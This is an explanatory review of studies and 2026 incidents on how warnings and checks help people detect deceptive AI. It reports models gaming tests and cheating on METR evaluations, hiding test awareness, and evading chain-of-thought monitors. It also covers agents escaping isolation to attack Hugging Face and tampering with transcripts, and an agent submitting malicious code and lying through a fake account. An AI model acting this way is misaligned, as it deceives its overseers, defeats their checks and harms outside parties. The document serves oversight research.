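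*AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues, 2026) compared warnings before a conversation with warnings during it. The 150 participants used a chatbot to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. The researchers had scripted ten manipulative messages, which included flattery and a one-sided comparison of two hotels. Some participants read a briefing about such tactics beforehand, while others saw a cartoon dog bark whenever software detected one of these tactics. Half of those briefed also had to write an example of a manipulative message, and half of those warned during the conversation had to reply to each warning. A control group received no warning.

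| Warning | Manipulative recommendations followed | Manipulative messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 3.7% |
| Briefing | 60.0% | 10.0% |
| Briefing with a writing exercise | 59.3% | 10.7% |
| During the conversation | 53.7% | 4.3% |
| During the conversation, with a written reply | 63.0% | 0.7% |

Only the participants who could dismiss the warning during the conversation followed significantly fewer recommendations than the control group. Having to write a reply took participants more effort and had no detectable benefit. None of the warnings significantly increased how often people flagged manipulative messages, and 80 per cent of participants flagged none. The experiment had only 30 people in each group, so it could easily have missed moderate differences.

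In one of the choices, the chatbot warmly recommended a hotel that had a lower rating and a higher price than the one nearby, and participants could compare the two through links to their Google listings. Half the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13 per cent of those who received dismissible warnings. The choice of hotel doesn't show whether the warned participants compared the listings more carefully or just distrusted the praise.

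The software also raised about four alarms per person on messages that the researchers had not scripted as manipulative. In the group with dismissible warnings, these were roughly a third of all alarms. A few may have been correct, because the chatbot occasionally used a manipulative tactic without being instructed to. People may also have become less willing to follow the chatbot's good advice, but the compliance figures cover only manipulative recommendations.

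### Warnings about mistakes

Researchers have more often studied warnings that an AI system can be wrong. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts this work by whether each experiment examined scepticism, verification or reliance. For example, a doctor who reads a warning may trust an AI diagnosis less, look up the symptoms, or disregard the diagnosis. Only looking up the symptoms is a check. One experiment in the paper's table compared a general warning with no warning for people receiving diagnostic advice, but examined only how much they relied on the advice.

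A precise error warning can make checking seem unnecessary. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on lie detection, some participants learned before their final guess that the AI had identified the right person in only one of five sets (20 per cent). People who know this can rely less on the AI without checking its answers. That works reasonably well if the system's future mistakes resemble its past ones, but a system that behaves well until someone trusts it could have an excellent accuracy rate up to that point.

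*Banal Deception Human-AI Ecosystems* reports interviews about how people check ChatGPT's answers in daily life. One participant began checking only after noticing a false answer, while another checked nearly all answers in detail. Nine of 11 participants decided whether to check based on how much the task mattered. This is a sensible use of effort, but it leaves false answers on less important tasks undetected, so users may overestimate how reliable the system is. Some participants also found it hard to check answers outside their expertise, where they often most need help.

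Checking more sources may not lead to better answers. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of people searching for information with chatbots, the number of other web pages participants opened did not predict higher accuracy. The paper attributes this partly to anchoring, in which the chatbot's answer shapes how people judge what they read next. Participants who highly trusted chatbots tended to verify answers with the chatbot itself instead of comparing independent sources.

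Page counts measure how much people check, but not how well. Someone who opens the one official record that settles a question has checked better than someone who opens five pages that repeat the same error. People may also open more pages when a question is difficult, which could hide a real benefit of checking. The finding is therefore weak evidence that checking is useless, but it is a good reason not to use the number of sources to measure the quality of checking.

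### More effort and more errors

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) studied evaluators who were not specifically warned about deception. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains an AI model to produce outputs that people rate highly. If people sometimes approve of wrong answers, the model may learn to make wrong answers more convincing.

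Wen and colleagues hired 35 people to judge answers about long passages and 10 experienced student programmers to judge computer programs. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. Some outputs came from a model before RLHF and others from the same model afterwards, but the evaluators didn't know which. For the reading questions, the researchers trained the model in two ways, one using ratings of arguments about that type of question and the other using general ratings of chatbot answers.

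| Task and training | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general ratings | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate, but evaluators approved their outputs more often. On the reading task, evaluators chose between two answers, so an error rate of 58.5 per cent is worse than guessing.

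Reduced effort by the evaluators does not explain the result. They used the full three minutes for the reading questions both before and after RLHF. For programs, they spent an average of 558 seconds after RLHF, compared with 540 before, and ran slightly more tests with more varied inputs. The limit was 600 seconds, so they had little time to do more.

The type of test matters more than the number of tests. In a pilot study, evaluators wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers trained the programming model by rewarding it for passing the two simplest tests of each problem. After training, some of its wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote. One passed four such tests and convinced the evaluator that it was certainly correct, although it passed only 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests for that problem. The programs had also become harder to read, which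 pushed evaluators to test them instead of following their logic. Evaluators who responded by writing several more simple tests would have had the same problem, because the model had been trained to pass tests of that kind.

The experiment used small, older models, and the reward in the programming task closely imitated the evaluators' habits. It shows that training against a predictable check can defeat that check, but its percentages are a poor guide to current systems. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, people's acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less.

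The same researchers also tried a probe, a tool that uses a model's internal activity to estimate whether its output is faulty. An earlier probe had detected flawed programs from a deliberately sabotaged model almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.993. A similar probe did little better than chance on the model trained with RLHF. A reviewer who runs a tool designed to find tampering may therefore be falsely reassured about a model that has learned to produce convincing errors without anyone tampering with it.

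### Learning that an adviser is wrong

The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' main experiment judged each question only once. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) later examined whether people become more careful after repeated bad advice. They asked participants 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then had them discuss five of the questions with an AI adviser. Depending on the group, the AI argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four discussions. The researchers used the fifth to measure how far participants still followed the AI.

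When participants saw the correct answer after each discussion, an AI adviser that had always been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the adviser that had always been right and 48 per cent for the one that had always been wrong, a difference that was not statistically reliable. Participants began with a lot of trust in the AI and lowered it only when they had evidence of its mistakes.

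The questions were hard, and an earlier group of students had answered only 47 per cent of them correctly, about the same as guessing between two options. The instructions prohibited outside sources. Participants therefore had to judge the AI's arguments with little knowledge of the subject and no way to check facts. The feedback gave them independent evidence about the AI's record, but too late to help with the question they had just answered.

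The consent form told participants that the study involved some deception, but not that the AI might argue for false answers. Everyone received the same form, so Jones and colleagues could not measure the effect of this notice. Despite the notice, participants continued to follow an adviser that was always wrong unless they saw the correct answers.

Reviewers who have no answer key can ask the AI to explain itself, but they need some way to check the explanation before relying on it, as auditors do when a manager's explanation reassures them. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing* (2024), about 1,200 participants rated whether statements were true, read feedback from an AI system, and could then revise their ratings. Deceptive systems that gave explanations were more convincing than honest ones and could strengthen belief in false statements.

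### What an evaluator believes the AI did

Evaluators' mistakes can also affect a system's later behaviour if developers train it on their ratings. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) discusses an early example in which people rated videos of an AI trying to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but from the camera's angle it appeared to be holding it. People rated these attempts highly and so rewarded the wrong behaviour.

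Lang and Forré describe behaviour in terms of features, such as "the hand is near the ball" and "the hand grasps the ball". The true value of an attempt is the sum, over all features, of

how far the feature is present × how much the person values it

The person's rating is the sum of

how far the person believes the feature is present × how much the person values it

Warning a reviewer that the AI may be cheating might lower their scores without helping them tell real grasps from false ones. Suppose a reviewer gives 1 point for being near the ball and 10 for grasping it. If they believe every video, they give both a real grasp and a false one 11 points. If the warning makes them think each apparent grasp has a 50% chance of being real, they give both 6. A second camera would let them see the difference.

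| What happened | Believes every video | Half believes every grasp | Has a second camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hand grasps the ball | 11 | 6 | 11 |
| The hand is only in front of the ball | 11 | 6 | 1 |

A person who is generally suspicious rates both the real and the false grasp lower, but this gives the AI no more reason to grasp the ball than before. The second camera does give the AI more reason to grasp it, because it changes the person's belief about only the false grasp.

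Lang and Forré propose that developers model what evaluators believe. If developers know that the person thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the good rating as approval of grasping and train the AI to do that. This may not work if people believe in every video that the hand is both near the ball and grasping it, because all their ratings will be 11 and nobody can tell how many of those points are for the grasp. Lang and Forré prove that this uncertainty disappears if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough across the available observations to separate the features. Their work is theoretical, and they did not test real evaluators. Anyone applying it would also need to know which evaluators had received a warning, since a rating of 6 could mean a poor attempt or a suspicious evaluator.

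### Telling code reviewers what to look for

A narrow instruction may help reviewers more than general suspicion does. *Less is More* (Braz and Aeberhard, 2022) reports an online experiment with 150 participants, most of whom had at least three years' experience as professional developers. Asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve the result, even when the researchers tailored it to the code and its vulnerabilities.

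If the probability of detection rose eightfold, it started at 12.5 per cent or less. If the figure refers to odds, as is common in such analyses, the starting probability could have been higher. For example, an eightfold rise in the odds would increase a detection rate of 20 per cent to about 67 per cent. Either way, the effect is large for a simple instruction that gives no new evidence to reviewers, who already had the code but had not been reading it with security in mind.

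The instruction differs from a warning that a contributor may be lying. It tells reviewers which kind of flaw to look for, and an honest programmer can introduce a vulnerability by accident. In this respect it resembles the experiment by Knapp and Knapp, in which auditors rated risk more accurately when they knew the purpose was to assess fraud. However, a reviewer who concentrates on security could overlook a wrong refund calculation or flag safe code as dangerous, even while detecting more vulnerabilities.

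*Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) describes an earlier experiment in which developers often missed a well-known vulnerability that was easy to detect. When the researchers told those who had missed it that the code contained a vulnerability, a significant share found it, which shows that they could recognise the flaw once they searched for it. But real reviewers rarely know that a flaw is present, and one who only suspects a flaw must also decide when to stop looking.

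### Checking an AI's claims against the record

A reviewer may need to examine more than the text of an AI system's report about software. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested seven AI models on software tasks in Chinese and English. Some tasks had impossible or conflicting requirements, and the researchers classed a response as deceptive if the model recognised the problem but still presented the goal as achievable. In other tasks, the user openly asked for help misleading someone, for example by inventing test results.

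Without any added reward or pressure, the models gave deceptive responses in 50 per cent of the impossible tasks and 64 per cent of the tasks where the user asked for deception. On the impossible tasks, the rates ranged from 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5 to 90.8 per cent for Gemini-3.5-Flash. GPT-5.5's rate rose to 55 per cent when the user added pressure, such as a threat of negative consequences for failure, so reviewers should be cautious about trusting a model because it was honest in a test without such pressure. The researchers designed all these tasks to elicit deception, so the rates don't show how common deception is in everyday work.

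In one case, a user asked GPT-5.5 for a test plan that would prove a system had no defects, although the team had only three days and 50 test records. Under pressure, the model redefined a "zero-defect launch" as one with no open blocking defects within the current tests, then concluded that the system met this standard. The plan was detailed and consistent, so someone who read only the plan could easily miss the change. Liu and colleagues recommend checking the model's final recommendation against the original requirements and any limitations it stated.

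Another user asked DeepSeek-V4-Pro to report that a failed software release had succeeded. The model wrote that the new version was running normally, although the user had said in the request that the old version was still in use. The report would deceive whoever received it, probably without having seen the request. For such cases, Liu and colleagues recommend checking the report's claims and omissions against test results, logs and deployment records.

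These suggestions change the kind of check reviewers do, but the researchers drew them from examples and did not test whether they help reviewers catch more deception. Two researchers who labelled 100 responses initially disagreed on nine, even with the request, the response and written criteria in front of them. An ordinary reviewer would usually have less information and less time. The records must also be outside the AI system's control. If an AI agent can edit the deployment log, it could make the log match a false report, and comparing the two would not reveal the deception.

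## How evaluators of AI systems have responded to suspected deception

AI developers and outside evaluators have published accounts of what they did when a system seemed to cheat, hide something or behave differently when tested. They involve real systems and experienced reviewers, which most of the experiments lacked. However, reviewers were not randomly assigned to suspect deception, and most of the organisations are describing their own work.

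### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) tests AI systems, partly by estimating their time horizons. A system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating if it improves its score by exploiting a bug in the test or using a forbidden method. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

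METR normally marks detected cheating as a failure. This time it also published the results of two other treatments.

| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at 20-hour tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if the evaluator counts cheating as failure, 70 per cent if the evaluator counts it as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator leaves those attempts out. Its time horizon could therefore be below, above or at 20 hours, depending on how the evaluator treats cheating.

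Each way of counting the cheating attempts has a flaw. Counting them as failures can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to do the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes credits the model with many hours of skilled work for finding a leaked answer, and the resulting figure was far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The upper end of that estimate's interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. All three estimates also depend on METR having caught the cheating, because undetected cheating counts as success in each.

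METR concluded that none of the figures was a robust measurement. It then used other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to judge that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing systems. This evidence also has weaknesses, because OpenAI supplied the scores and the trend is based on earlier models. METR drew a more cautious conclusion because of its suspicion, but it did not produce a test that Sol couldn't cheat on.

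METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved so openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If future models appear to misbehave much less, METR may become more worried, since those models may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether models are cheating less or hiding it better.

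METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result, but OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information.

### When the system recognises the test

Marking cheating differently doesn't help if a system behaves well only when it detects that it is being tested, because it could pass and then misbehave in use. Detecting a test, known as evaluation awareness, isn't deception in itself, since a model may flag a scenario as artificial and then do what it would have done anyway.

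Evaluators first noticed that models suspected they were being tested largely because the models wrote about it in their reasoning. Anthropic looked for this suspicion inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, by identifying patterns of internal activity associated with ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". According to a summary by Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, suppressing these patterns cut the rate at which the model mentioned being tested from 80 per cent to between 0 and 40 per cent. Misaligned behaviour, which conflicts with what the developers intended, rose from 0 per cent to between 1 and 9 per cent.

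The original score of zero may therefore have been too favourable. But one of the suppressed patterns was associated with AI safety in general, so Anthropic may have removed some of the model's caution as well as its awareness of the test. The altered model may also behave differently from the ordinary one in real use.

In January 2026, Anthropic gave two early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 to Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the account in Anthropic's system card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests. Apollo found no egregious misalignment in preliminary testing but observed "high levels of verbalized evaluation awareness". The longer quotation in gentic.news' *The Hidden Challenge of AI Evaluation* shows that Apollo did not think it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

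Apollo withheld judgement, although a less suspicious evaluator could have reported the absence of egregious misalignment as a clean result. Ivanov's summary is that Apollo could not evaluate the model properly. This goes further than the quoted passage, because Apollo left open the possibility that more work could help.

For its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic drew on reports from staff who had used the model and on an outside pilot whose users had agreed to the analysis. It also repeated its automated audits while suppressing internal signs of evaluation awareness. According to *Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 2*, a commentary on the document, the suppression made the model mention being tested less often but had little effect on awareness it didn't mention. Counting only the written remarks would therefore overstate how much evaluation awareness had fallen.

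Anthropic estimated this unspoken awareness in a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the findings, reports that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29 per cent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The model also mentioned testing about 30 per cent more often than Opus 4.6, although Anthropic attributed this mainly to more refusals and a change in how the model phrased them. The frequency of such remarks is a poor measure of awareness if it can fall while awareness persists and rise because of a change in wording.

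Another response is to make the tests more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI placed four models in simulated jobs as research assistants at an AI laboratory and looked for sabotage of safety research. It found none, even with its improved set-up, but when asked, the models could still reliably distinguish the tests from ordinary use.

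That does not mean they made the distinction during the tests, when nobody had asked them to. Two of the models also often refused certain safety research tasks, which limits what the tests can show, because a model that refuses a task cannot sabotage it. OpenAI has tried tests based on real use of its products and, according to Longterm Wiki, found that models showed far less evaluation awareness in those tests.

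### METR's doubts about Opus 4.6

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR considered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding misaligned goals from its assessment. METR marked its agreement as "Uncertain", partly because of evaluation awareness and partly because others had found some less serious misbehaviour that the assessment had missed.

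Anthropic relied heavily on new scenarios that its software generated for each test. METR expected models to recognise that these were artificial too, which would make them much less of a surprise than an unannounced stock count.

METR asked more than two dozen questions and changed some of its criticisms in response to the answers. For example, it had worried that Anthropic's training tasks might reward power-seeking. It downgraded this concern from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results from an automated scan of the tasks and described a basic human review of the 4 per cent that the scan had failed to cover.

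In another answer, Anthropic disclosed methodological problems in a test of how well the model could complete suspicious side tasks unnoticed, and said the model's true performance was probably lower than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more inclined to expect undetected problems in other experiments. Finding problems in one experiment might reasonably lead a reviewer to check the others more closely.

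METR agreed that the risk of the model's misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. It would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Real use is valuable evidence because it doesn't look artificial the way a test does. But a few weeks without a major incident are weak evidence about a system that might misbehave only when a rare opportunity arises, and serious misuse of the model's abilities could go unnoticed for longer than that.

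### Records that the agents could alter

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cyber test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to leave messages for one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked.

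Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, which recorded their actions and reasoning, and at least 20 per cent expressed interest in tampering with them. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, therefore had a specific reason to distrust the transcripts, which were their main evidence.

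On their first two visits to OpenAI, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which the company had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They questioned how OpenAI had assembled the data and pointed out that it was incomplete. For a third visit, OpenAI provided a broader set, chosen with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. Altogether, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They used the wider data to correct some of their ideas. For example, they learned that a recurring term on the board was an agent's name, not a phase of a project as they had thought.

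To test whether the new set was complete, they then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their set produced well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. Starting with the messages was important because rereading the transcripts could not reveal that others were missing. Many transcripts also had gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had covered a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board.

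The investigators also looked for false entries. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7 per cent, contained entries that recorded a different action from the one the agent had carried out. All of these were small, obvious experiments. The investigators found no subtle or extensive falsification. They argued that if agents had managed to erase their traces completely, some less successful attempts would probably have been visible, but they could not rule out complete erasure. They also could not be sure that the message board was intact, because OpenAI collected its copy on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that held it.

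The three investigators could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to other AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The same model had powered about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The analysis agents produced well over a thousand pages, and the investigators could check only part of it by hand. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets.

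The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change with a harmless description. The first analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second, asked to look again, suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since the other attackers had approved the change. The investigators didn't catch the analysis agents lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed.

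AI let the investigators examine far more, but a second opinion from the same model was not independent in the way a customer's reply to an auditor can be. Human readers or an unrelated model could have checked a random sample of the conclusions, though unrelated models may share some weaknesses.

OpenAI set the dates under investigation, supplied the data and could redact non-public information from the report. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. It accepted no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. METR also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its editorial decisions, but it stood by its findings.

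### Less revealing written reasoning

The agents' written reasoning, or chain of thought, was valuable evidence in the Hugging Face case. The agents often explained in it how they hoped to fool the scorer, and did not seem interested in disguising this. The investigators weren't sure why, but suggested that the agents may not have expected a scorer to read their reasoning.

A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that this kind of evidence had become less reliable. Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed.

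These tests measured what Astra could do when instructed. OpenAI's other tests suggested that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security rules. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour.

Fewer flags may mean better behaviour, worse detection or some of each. Suppose an older model misbehaves 100 times and a monitor flags 80 of the cases, while a newer model misbehaves 80 times and the monitor flags 40. The number of flags has halved, although misbehaviour has fallen by only a fifth. OpenAI's evasion results make the flag count harder to interpret, but they don't establish that worse detection lowered the count in the simulation.

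OpenAI concluded that it needed to develop ways to audit alignment beyond examining the chain of thought. In the meantime, it extended its monitoring to all external use in which Astra operates tools. The main change is that OpenAI now monitors far more activity. Its internal monitors read the model's actions as well as its reasoning, so some of their evidence doesn't depend on what the model writes about its intentions. But OpenAI still relies on written reasoning, and it announces no replacement for it in the overview.

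### Malicious code in an open-source project

People outside the AI laboratories usually can't see any of an agent's reasoning. In late July 2026, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to myNetwork, a small open-source project, while attempting a cybersecurity challenge for AISI. It had wrongly concluded that compromising the project would help it complete the challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), a human maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public opened it in a secure environment.

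Reuters (2026) identified the member of the public as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student who was contributing to projects to improve his résumé. He noticed the malicious code and posted a warning. The agent denied the accusation and used a second account under a false name to support its side. Demir began to wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly.

Demir settled the question by testing the code, so he didn't have to rely on either account. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that he ran it in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of his computer, and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. SC Media places this test after the agent's denials, but Gooding's *UK Cyber Test* places it before Demir's warning, so it is unclear how much the argument changed his checking. According to Gooding, running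 the code briefly gave the agent control inside the sandbox, but it didn't escape or obtain any credentials. Running the code on an unprotected computer could have been dangerous.

The maintainer eventually rejected the code "for security reasons" and confirmed that it was malicious. The published accounts do not describe what the maintainer examined. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, who may have tested the code, read it again or relied on Demir's findings. There is also no evidence that the maintainer suspected an AI. Demir told Reuters, "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me."

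His mistake about the author did no harm because he was testing what the code did. Judging whether the two accounts belonged to real people would have been harder, since the agent could invent supporters and edit its earlier posts. Running the code worked well here because it contained something plainly harmful. It would be less useful against a subtle flaw, like those in the Linux case, that a careless programmer might also have written.

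### What AISI found in its other runs

AISI learned of the incident separately on 28 July, when its security software detected data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. Staff first traced the alert to one run in which the agent had submitted the malicious code. AISI stopped the related tests within an hour, then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge using automated scans and manual analysis by experts. Gooding puts the total across these runs at 212,840 messages.

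The review identified 19 unauthorised actions in 10 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Widening the check helped because the reviewers read records from runs that had not prompted the original alarm. DHInsights reports that AISI is also scanning roughly 40,000 earlier runs, which could show whether similar behaviour had gone unnoticed. AISI still doesn't know how far the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

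Before the incident, AISI had no monitoring designed to watch these tests live. It now plans to add some, with a separate AI model that checks actions before the agent carries them out. It is also restricting internet access and checking that agents can solve each task by the intended route, because a misconfigured prompt had made some runs seem impossible.

### Changes announced and changes tested

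AISI plans to introduce new monitoring, and its report gives no results for it. OpenAI has already changed its procedures. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the company paused some of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack while it strengthened isolation, network controls and monitoring. It restarted a large training run on 28 August, after introducing new safety and security requirements. This account doesn't show how much deception the new procedures would catch.

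A developer can measure how well its monitors detect deception by having a model attempt known deceptions and counting how many the monitors catch. OpenAI ran evasion tests of this kind on Astra and found weaknesses in its monitors. Such tests are more informative than a count of real incidents, which leaves out those nobody noticed. However, a model told to evade monitors may behave differently from one that does so without being told to.

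Outside reviewers could also check whether the changes work. AISI intends to have METR independently review its incident, but the two were still settling the scope when AISI published its report. The Hugging Face investigation did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes, or how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to trace such misbehaviour to its causes, including particular parts of a model's training.
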